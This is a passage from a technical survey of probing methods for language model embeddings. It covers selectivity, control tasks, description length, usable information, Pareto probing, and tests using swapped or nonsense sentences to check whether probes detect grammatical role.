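Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction using the equations of Pimentel and colleagues. They rearranged the formula for the loss:

loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

H(*T*) depends only on the labels, so a low loss can come from an informative embedding, which makes I(*T*; *R*) large, or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes the KL term small.

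This distinction is valid, but narrower than the one Hewitt and Liang meant. The KL term cannot fall below zero, so a probe cannot push the loss below what the embedding allows, however much it learns. For a single embedding, a better probe only makes the estimate more accurate, as Pimentel and colleagues argued. The distinction matters when researchers compare two embeddings. In Turkish, BERT did worse than fastText because of the KL terms, although in theory BERT's embeddings contain at least as much information.

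Zhu and Rudzicz then argued that selectivity and gain are equivalent if researchers measure both with the loss instead of accuracy. Apart from constants, each criterion has an error equal to the probe's KL term on the real task minus its KL term on the control. To show that these errors match, they assume perfect randomness: the random labels are independent of the embeddings, and the control vectors are independent of the real labels. Neither original method meets this assumption. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word type, which lets a probe memorise them, and the fastText control vectors account for 3.48 of the 4.48 bits in English dependency labels. The proof therefore applies to idealised versions of the two methods.

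Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria in practice. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the probes by each criterion. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Rankings compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (loss) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
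| Selectivity (accuracy) and selectivity (loss) | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gain (accuracy) and gain (loss) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The correlations do not support Zhu and Rudzicz's claim that the two criteria "highly agree". They base it on the correlations in the top row being about as high as those in the other two rows, which they call "very strong baselines". But all nine correlations are weak, so this similarity does not show strong agreement. The measures compared in the top row also differ in both criterion and unit. A fairer test would have compared selectivity and gain in the same unit, but Zhu and Rudzicz do not report that correlation. Belinkov nevertheless repeats in his survey that the criteria are almost equivalent both theoretically and empirically.

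The two criteria rank individual probes very differently, but there is better evidence that they agree on general patterns. By both criteria, probes were worse if training stopped too early and better with a little weight decay. Smaller probes usually did better, but the very smallest were not the best. The two criteria therefore lead to similar advice about how to train a probe.

### A language model that does well on random labels

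Using selectivity to judge a probe assumes that any success on random labels comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a clear exception, using GPT-2 itself in place of a classifier. For coreference, GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by the two mentions and predicts a special token that stands for true or false. Training adjusts only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, and leaves GPT-2's weights frozen.

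They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, on the normal GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table shows accuracy on part-of-speech tags and on a control task with one random tag per word:

| Method | Tags, trained GPT-2 | Tags, random weights | Control, trained GPT-2 | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
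| Hidden layer | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting looks worst by selectivity, with 19.8 points compared with 24.4 for the hidden-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it looks best in the comparison with random weights, because on a model with random weights it barely beats the 12.6 percent from always choosing the most common tag.

GPT-2 cannot have learned the random tags in its original training, but something it did learn must have helped the prefix learn them. This was probably a way of encoding words that makes them easy to tell apart. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect a good model.

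Li, Cotterell and Sachan rely on the comparison with random weights and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. That is true with an untrained model, but with a trained one, prompting can memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so it could also have memorised some of the real tags. The random-weight and arbitrary-tag controls rule out different explanations, and a study that reports only one leaves the other explanation open.

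In the same study, prompting reached 85.5 percent on semantic roles, compared with 33.4 percent on random weights. On coreference, prompting reached 90.5 percent, the hidden-layer probe 87.1 and the linear probe 81.2. With random weights, all three scored 78.3 percent on coreference, the same as always giving the most common answer. The improvement above that level required GPT-2's training, but without a control task for coreference, it is unclear how much of it came from memorised word pairs.

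Measuring selectivity can still reveal mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes appeared to decode an object's colour from six language models, scoring above 0.88 when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten guesses counted. They did equally well on the control task, so the apparent finding was false for all six models. A baseline that ignored the embeddings would probably have exposed the problem too, because there were only about eight colours.

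### The shared question: ease of extraction

Both sides accept that BERT can make syntax easier to extract without adding information. Pimentel and colleagues said so in 2020 and urged researchers to study ease of extraction, but they did not propose a measure of it. They warned that counting a probe's layers would not be enough to measure it, since a probe with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is large enough.

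Hewitt and colleagues accept the data-processing argument but conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They compare the sentence to an encrypted document and the embedding to its decrypted version. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much work it takes to extract the information, even if that means breaking the code. But someone without the key can use only the decrypted version. A language model's contribution is the work it has already done to make the information usable.

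Two of the original critics soon moved closer to this view. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) acknowledge that the earlier analysis described only the limit of unlimited data, where "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". They still disagree with Hewitt and Liang's focus on how much the probe can memorise, and judge how easy information is to extract by how much a learner can get from a limited number of examples.

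The same problem affects methods that change a network's internal states to find out which algorithm it follows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which Pimentel co-wrote, proved that under reasonable assumptions any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this result but assumes that networks store information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the mapping may be.

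## What can be measured instead of accuracy?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one of them needed a hundred times as many labelled examples or a much larger network. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several measures that capture this difference. Some penalize a probe for its size or for the number of examples it learns from. Others fix the kind of probe in advance and measure how many bits of information the best probe of that kind can extract.

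### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending data. Alice has embeddings and their labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If her probe gives the correct label probability *p*, encoding that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a better probe makes the encoded labels shorter. Bob needs the same probe to decode them, so Alice has to convey that too. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

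With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its design, its starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without any model, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the data. The total is

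online code length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1),

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe after training on the first *i* blocks. An embedding that lets the probe learn from few examples produces a short code.

Suppose Alice has eight yes/no labels to send, such as whether each noun is a subject. The table shows the probability that the probe gives to each correct label, and the cost of the block:

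| Labels | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | no probe yet, 2.0 bits | no probe yet, 2.0 bits |
| 3 and 4 | 0.80 each, 0.6 bits | 0.50 each, 2.0 bits |
| 5 to 8 | 0.95 each, 0.3 bits | 0.60 each, 2.9 bits |
| Total | 2.9 bits | 6.9 bits |

Without a probe, each message would take 8 bits. Both probes assign the highest probability to the correct answer for each of the last four labels, so their accuracy there is the same, but the control labels take almost ten times as many bits.

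With the variational code, Alice does send the probe. The formula is

variational code length = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)].

Here α is the prior distribution over the probe's weights, which Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution that Alice reaches through training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, which rises as β moves away from α. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels *y* given the embeddings *x*. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions takes few bits, because Alice can send it imprecisely. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need.

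They tested both codes on part-of-speech tags and Hewitt and Liang's control task, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with code lengths in kilobits:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
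| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and random labels differs by less than 6 points, but the code for the random labels is more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels take more bits to encode. The variational probes started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. At layer 1, training cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

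Code length also ranked the layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48 against 97.31 percent), but with another it was less accurate (97.38 against 97.48 percent). The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly for all five seeds.

Real tags have a much shorter code than the control's random tags even with the context-free vectors of layer 0, because words with similar vectors tend to share a part of speech. A shorter code than the control's therefore does not show that the embeddings capture context. The contribution of context is the drop in code length from 163 kilobits at layer 0 to 85 at layer 1.

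### Code lengths for roles and coreference

Voita and Titov also ran edge probes on dependency relations, semantic roles and coreference, comparing ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. These are the results for layer 1, with layer 0 as the baseline:

| Task | Vectors | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | no context | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
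| | random weights | 90.3 | 103 | 106 |
| | trained | 94.0 | 80 | 74 |
| Semantic roles | no context | 81.1 | 411 | 381 |
| | random weights | 84.4 | 306 | 365 |
| | trained | 91.9 | 228 | 212 |
| Coreference | no context | 89.9 | 57.4 | 60 |
| | random weights | 90.7 | 54.5 | 65 |
| | trained | 92.9 | 50.3 | 51 |

ELMo's context shortens the code for dependency relations by about half, but the code for coreference by only 12 to 15 percent. This fits the earlier finding that ELMo helps much more with grammar than with coreference.

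Description length does not separate trained from random weights as sharply as Voita and Titov suggest. On dependency relations, the random layers achieve 72 percent of the trained layer's gain in accuracy over layer 0, and a similar share of its saving in bits (71 percent with the variational code and 68 percent with the online code). On semantic roles, the random layers' share of the saving depends on the code, at 57 percent with one and 9 percent with the other.

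The online and variational codes give conflicting results on coreference. The random layers do worse than no context by the online code but slightly better by the variational code. At layer 2, the trained embeddings have a longer variational code than the random ones (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits) but a shorter online code (55 against 65 kilobits). Voita and Titov's conclusion that the codes agree holds well for part-of-speech tags, but a coreference study should report both.

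### When more data reverses the ranking

Description length depends on how many labels Alice sends. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that this can change which layer looks best. They repeated the part-of-speech test on ELMo with 461 labelled words and with 474,838. The code lengths are in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits:

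| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 461 words | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length, 474,838 words | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples needed | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With little data, the context-free vectors have the shortest code, probably because a probe can quickly learn the usual tags of common words from them. With more data, layer 1 has a shorter code than they do.

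The last two rows show the measures that Whitney and colleagues propose instead. The researcher first sets a loss ε that counts as solving the task, here 0.1 nats per word. If *L*(*n*) is the probe's expected loss after training on *n* examples, then

surplus description length = Σ max(0, *L*(*n*) − ε), summed over all *n*,

and the sample complexity is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ ε. If the probe never reaches the target, the researcher can report only a lower bound, as for layer 0 in the table. With 461 words, none of the layers reached it, so by these measures there was too little data to choose between them.

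Pimentel and Cotterell object that surplus description length can also grow without limit as the dataset grows. Their argument applies when ε is the lowest loss any probe could reach, because a probe with continuous weights keeps approaching that loss without reaching it. If ε is higher, surplus description length stops growing once the probe's loss falls below ε.

A recent variant needs no target. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

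excess description length = online code length − *n* × test loss.

This measure was developed to study whether fine-tuning a language model teaches it something new or brings out an ability it already has. It estimates how much the classifier learned from the labels that also helps on new data. The estimate is close to zero both when the classifier could already predict the labels and when the labels are pure noise, so a researcher has to report the test loss with it.

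### Usable information

Another approach leaves out the cost of learning and restricts the probe instead. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family *V*, which is the set of classifiers that someone may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label *T* for someone who has the embedding *R* and the best classifier in *V* is

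H_V(*T* | *R*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(*T* | *R*),

and the usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the embedding:

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *R*).

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, and BERT's embeddings contain no more of it than the text does. If *V* is a smaller family, a network's computation can increase usable information.

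In the earlier example of a passive clause, suppose one number in an embedding is +1 if the noun comes before the verb and −1 if it comes after, and another is +1 in active clauses and −1 in passive ones. A noun is the agent if the two numbers have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe can only assign each noun a probability of 0.5 of being the agent, so the linear usable information is 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can extract the full 1 bit. If the model's next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product, a linear probe can extract the full bit from that layer too.

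Xu and colleagues also proved that researchers can estimate usable information reliably from a sample. The possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for more flexible families. No comparable guarantee exists for mutual information when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions.

### Isolating what context adds

Researchers usually measure what context contributes by subtracting the lexical baseline's score from the contextual embedding's score. This can underestimate the contribution if the embedding has lost some of the information in the word itself. Suppose there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a noun is a subject or an object. The context-free vector leaves 0.6 bits of that uncertainty, the contextual embedding leaves 0.7, and the two together leave 0.2. Subtraction gives 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 bits, as if context had removed information.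 But adding the embedding to the context-free vector reduces the uncertainty by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 bits.

Conditional probing measures this second quantity. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline vector *B* joined to the embedding *R*, and another on *B* joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = H_V(*T* | *B*) − H_V(*T* | *B*, *R*).

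They used linear probes on single words, so a dependency probe had to name the relation of "onion" to its head without receiving the head. These are the results for ELMo, in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

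The work on control tasks left open whether probes do better on layer 1 than on layer 2 only because words are easier to identify from layer 1. Conditioning on the word halves layer 1's lead on parts of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so word identity accounts for much of that lead. On dependency relations, the lead shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. Layer 1 therefore makes more contextual information about grammatical relations available to a linear probe than layer 2 does.

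In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information from context persists much deeper into the network. For dependency relations, conditioning reduced the differences between layers.

Hewitt and colleagues did not test coreference. A coreference study could use the context-free vectors of both mentions as *B*, to exclude what a probe can learn from word pairs such as "company" and "it". To compare the mentions, the probe would need a hidden layer or a product of the two embeddings.

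The conditional gain depends on the data as well as the embeddings. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) demonstrates this with small Transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. On data in which an important quantity was harder to infer, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a probe could have gained also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The models still captured about 95 percent of the possible gain, so the drop came mostly from the data rather than from worse internal vectors.

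Garg therefore recommends placing every score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For grammatical role, the lexical baseline is a natural floor. The ceiling depends on the model. In a GPT-style model, it is how well the role can be predicted from the text up to and including the word. Researchers usually have to estimate this by training a strong classifier on the text, and if the estimate is too low, the embedding looks better than it is.

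### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal alone. They train many probes of different complexity and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, called the hypervolume, summarises the trade-off in a single number.

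For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix *W* or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. To get probes of different complexity, they varied λ in the training objective

−Σ log *p*(correct label) + λ‖*W*‖_*,

where a larger λ forces *W* to be smaller. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels of individual tokens and measured how many the probe could memorise in its training set.

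If simplicity were the only goal, one-hot vectors, which only identify each word, would be best. A very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, and one-hot vectors make that as easy to read as possible. On part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm.

Pimentel and colleagues blame the tasks. A dictionary that returns the most frequent label from the training set gets 86 percent of English part-of-speech tags right. It gets 68 percent of dependency relations right when it receives both words, so little room remains for context. They therefore had probes find the head of every word, which amounts to parsing the sentence. The hypervolumes for that task were:

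| Language | One-hot | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads clearly in Basque, English and Finnish and narrowly in Turkish, but is slightly behind fastText in Marathi. So for studying grammatical role, finding the subject of a verb is a more informative task than naming the relation between two given words. Likewise, choosing an antecedent from many candidates tests coreference better than judging one pair.

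### Learning from a limited dataset

Pimentel and Cotterell responded that even easy tasks are hard if the probe has few examples. Their Bayesian mutual information measures what a learner can extract after seeing a particular dataset *d* of *N* labelled examples:

I_θ(*R* → *T* | *d*) = H_θ(*T* | *d*) − H_θ(*T* | *R*, *d*).

The first term is the average log loss, in bits, of predicting each label from the label frequencies in *d*. The second is the average log loss of a probe that was trained on *d* and receives the embedding. The learner starts with a prior over the probe's weights, which Pimentel and Cotterell chose so that the information is zero before any training. With unlimited data, the information approaches the usable information for that family of probes, or the full mutual information if the family includes the true relationship.

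Unlike mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on datasets ranging from one example to a whole treebank in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. On English dependency relations, BERT and related models gave negative information when data was scarce, so a learner would have predicted better by ignoring their embeddings. FastText gave positive information at the same dataset sizes. With more data, the contextual embeddings became more informative than fastText, and ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, provided the most information in English.

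Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting, since BERT's vectors have many dimensions and their prior was weak. Another cause may be that they used only the single most probable set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible weights, as a true Bayesian learner would. Using a single set tends to make predictions from small datasets overconfident.

### How many examples a comparison needs

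A difference in accuracy between two embeddings or layers may also be due to chance when the dataset is small. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how much data a reliable comparison requires. The researcher first measures the difference in a small pilot study. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training examples needed so that chance should shift each score by at most half that difference. This number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much data.

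They checked the recommendations by simulating statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, with a target of at least 0.8. In a comparison of BERT and GloVe on verb tense, about 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples were enough, but the formula's recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot.

The formula also contains an error. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, and Zhu and colleagues allow each weight 2³² possible values. That gives (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but they count 2³² × 769. With the correct count, a recommendation of about 325,000 examples would become roughly 115 million, which is useless as guidance. The simulations do not depend on this formula, and researchers can apply them to any probing dataset.

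Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with one that had 20 hidden units on detecting whether words in a sentence had been swapped. They could not tell the two probes apart even with 65,000 training examples, and no realistic amount of data would have been enough.

### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy remains the usual measure. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it the standard proxy for how accessible information is. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a study of syntax in language models, scores its probes by the proportion of correct links in the parse tree.

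The online code has been easy to adopt because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to find where models encode gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it for the sound features of letters, and reports a compression score, which is the length of the message without a probe divided by the online code length. The eight-label example would score 2.7 on the real task and 1.2 on the control.

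Compression scores are hard to compare between grammatical roles and coreference. Without a probe, encoding one of 49 dependency relations takes 5.6 bits, while encoding a yes/no coreference label takes 1 bit, so coreference labels leave much less to compress.

Usable information now has applications beyond probing for grammar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it and its conditional form to compare the internal vectors of different networks.

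Probing has become less common in research on syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in Transformers and found that probing studies on BERT-style models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. It links the drop to growing awareness of the method's limits. BERT and its variants still account for 58 percent of the results it collected, so there is little evidence on how these measures behave with newer models.

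### Choices that affect every measure

All of these measures depend on decisions that the embeddings do not settle:

| Measure | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|
| Variational code | probe design, prior, amount of data |
| Online code | probe design, training procedure, amount of data |
| Surplus description length | probe design, training procedure, target loss |
| Usable information | family of probes |
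| Conditional probing | family of probes, baseline |
| Pareto hypervolume | family of probes, measure of complexity |
| Bayesian mutual information | family of probes, prior, amount of data |

Voita and Titov found that code length gave the same results with ten different probe settings. However, all ten probes had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units and were tested on part-of-speech tags with ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a researcher can always pick a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple.

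Hewitt and colleagues suggest treating the family of probes as a hypothesis about how a model encodes information. A linear probe for grammatical role tests whether subjects and objects lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and the structural probe tests whether distances in a parse tree match squared distances between vectors. A poor result counts against that hypothesis, but the information may still be present in another form.

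## Is the probe reading structure, or cues that go with it?

A probe can do well on all of these measures without detecting grammatical role. Suppose it calls a noun a subject if the noun names a person and an object if it names a thing. This rule works fairly well on ordinary text. The probe would have high selectivity because random labels don't follow the rule, and a short description length because the rule takes few examples to learn. But it would get both nouns wrong in "The onion chopped the chef". To find out whether a probe relies on such a cue, researchers need test sentences in which the cue predicts the wrong label.

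### Nouns in unexpected roles

In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for such cases in ordinary text. After training their probes, they divided the test nouns into typical and atypical ones. A noun was typical if the probe that receives only its fixed word vector predicted its actual role, and atypical if not. "Chef" would probably be typical as a subject and atypical as an object. Atypical nouns often occur in natural sentences, such as "The onion made the chef cry".

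On typical nouns, the probes for BERT-base were accurate from the first vectors through the last layer. On atypical nouns, their predictions mostly reflected the word itself in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. GPT-2 gave similar results. The low early accuracy follows partly from the definition of atypical nouns, since the fixed-vector probe gets every one of them wrong. The later rise is more informative, because the model must have added something to the noun's own vector.

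An average over all nouns hides this rise because most nouns are typical. (Papadimitriou and colleagues cite experiments in which English and Russian speakers successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject without knowing their order.) These invented figures show the effect:

| Nouns | Share of test set | Accuracy, early layer | Accuracy, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 95% | 95% |
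| Atypical | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

Accuracy on atypical nouns rises by 50 points, but the average rises by only 5. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the early layer already encodes grammatical role quite well.

### The same words in swapped roles

The other words in a sentence can reveal the role of an atypical noun. In "The onion made the chef cry", the word "cry" suggests that something happened to the chef. The probe might therefore be able to identify the noun's role from an embedding that reflects which words occur in the sentence but not their order.

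To test whether probes use word order, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subjects and objects of treebank sentences, as in "The onion chopped the chef". They swapped only nouns that were both singular or both plural, and left out pronouns and parts of compounds or full names. A method that ignores word order has to give "onion" the same role in both versions, so it is right exactly half the time. In the higher layers, the same probes classified both versions with high accuracy, so word order must affect the embeddings.

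Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether the embeddings record only roughly how early a noun comes in the sentence. They trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving none by more than two positions. Accuracy held steady on typical nouns but was close to chance on atypical ones. They concluded that general position is not enough to identify a noun's role.

The shuffling test is less decisive for short clauses, where moving words by up to two positions can reverse the nouns. "The chef chopped the onion" could become "The chopped onion chef the". Shuffling also breaks the rule that the noun just before the verb is the subject. A probe that followed this rule would succeed on the swapped sentences and fail on the shuffled ones, which is the pattern that Papadimitriou and colleagues found. Ruling out this explanation requires sentences with another noun between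 the subject and its verb.

### Sentences without meaning

Another way to separate grammar from word meaning is to remove the meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) replaces words in the test set of the English Web Treebank with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". "The chefs chop the onion" would become something like "The plonks strave the gwisp". Word endings and grammatical words like "the" stay, so the parse tree is the same.

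They trained two probes on embeddings of normal sentences from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The structural probe predicts distances in the parse tree and is scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the correct tree and is scored by the percentage of correct links. A probe that used only syntax should do equally well on normal and nonsense sentences.

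With the perceptron probe, the three models' scores fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three still beat the baselines. BERT was 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fastText vectors with word positions.

The structural probe's scores came closer to those of a baseline that ignores the words and always returns the most common links for a sentence of that length. This baseline scores the same on both kinds of sentence, so any loss in a model's lead is a drop in the model's own score:

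| Model | Lead on normal sentences | Lead on nonsense sentences | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.057 |

GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next. Such simple baselines do well partly because few trees are possible when the links have no direction or label. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, but more than a billion when the links have directions and labels.

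Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning. They did not conclude that the models lack syntax, because a probe trained on real words may miss structure in the embeddings of invented ones. They also represented each split word by the vector of its first piece, which often lacks the grammatical ending. Models probably split invented words more often than familiar ones, so this choice may also have contributed to the drop.

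Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided invented words by exchanging real ones. In one of their examples, "The service was friendly and fast" becomes "The interior was nuclear and fresh". Their probe had to find each word's head and name the relation. The table shows how often it got both right in English:

| Model | Normal sentences | Nonsense sentences |
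|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 67.9 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| mGPT | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-2 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

Across the five languages they tested, the drops ranged from 3.1 points for multilingual BERT in Russian to 13.5 for mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model, in Arabic. Some of the loss may come from faulty sentences, since the raters judged that only 78 percent of a sample of the English sentences were grammatical. Arps and colleagues take the high remaining scores as a sign that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

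However, their method preserves one lexical cue. A replacement must occur elsewhere in the treebank in the same syntactic context, so every new subject has already been a subject elsewhere. The exchange breaks up familiar combinations such as "chef" and "chopped", but it puts few nouns in roles that are unusual for them. This may be one reason why accuracy fell less on relation labels than on links. For multilingual BERT in English, it fell by 2.3 points on labels and 3.8 on links. The atypical nouns in the study by Papadimitriou and colleagues are therefore a harder test of grammatical role.

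### Neighbouring words as a cue

A probe could also work out a word's role from its neighbours, if the embedding records what they are. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much of this information is available. From the embedding of one word, their probe had to identify another word nearby, out of a vocabulary of 8,282:

| Word to identify | BERT-base, best layer | ELMo, best layer | ELMo, no context |
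|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

These figures probably understate how useful the information is, because for many tasks a similar word, such as "chop" for "chopped", would do almost as well.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that any study claiming to find linguistic structure should first reject the "context-only hypothesis" that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. For example, the embedding of "onion" might record that the two words before it are "chopped the". The probe could learn from its training data that a noun in this position is an object, and would then be inferring the role itself rather than reading it from the embedding. The swapped sentences don't rule this out, because swapping the nouns leaves the verb and article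 in place.

The usual baselines also leave open the possibility that the probe relies on neighbouring words. Control tasks measure only memorisation, and context-free vectors contain no information about neighbours. A random-weight encoder does mix in that information, but a trained model could beat it by recording the neighbours more clearly. Kunz and Kuhlmann also suggest that neighbours could explain the order of tasks across BERT's layers. Adjacent words are easiest to identify in layers 2 and 3, and words two positions away in layer 6. Tagging parts of speech depends mostly on adjacent words, while parsing also requires more distant ones.

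The hypothesis that the probe relies on neighbouring words is hard to reject because English marks grammatical role largely by word order, so information about those words is often enough to determine the role. Links between distant words offer a better test, since this information fades within a few words. In the study by Tenney and colleagues, ELMo's dependency scores stayed high over such links, which neighbouring words alone can hardly explain. But the edge probe received both words and only had to name the relation between them. Structural probes, which have to find the link, do much worse when the words are far apart.

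### Distance, depth and distracting nouns

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested which properties of a sentence cause structural probes to fail. They trained the structural and polar probes on web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and measured how often the probes recovered a true link. They varied three main factors:

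- **Linear distance** is the number of positions between the two linked words.
- **Syntactic depth** is the number of links between a word and the root of the tree.
- **Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal.

These factors tend to occur together in ordinary text, so they also generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link between subject and verb without adding a noun. Nesting clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", makes the innermost link deeper but keeps its two words adjacent.

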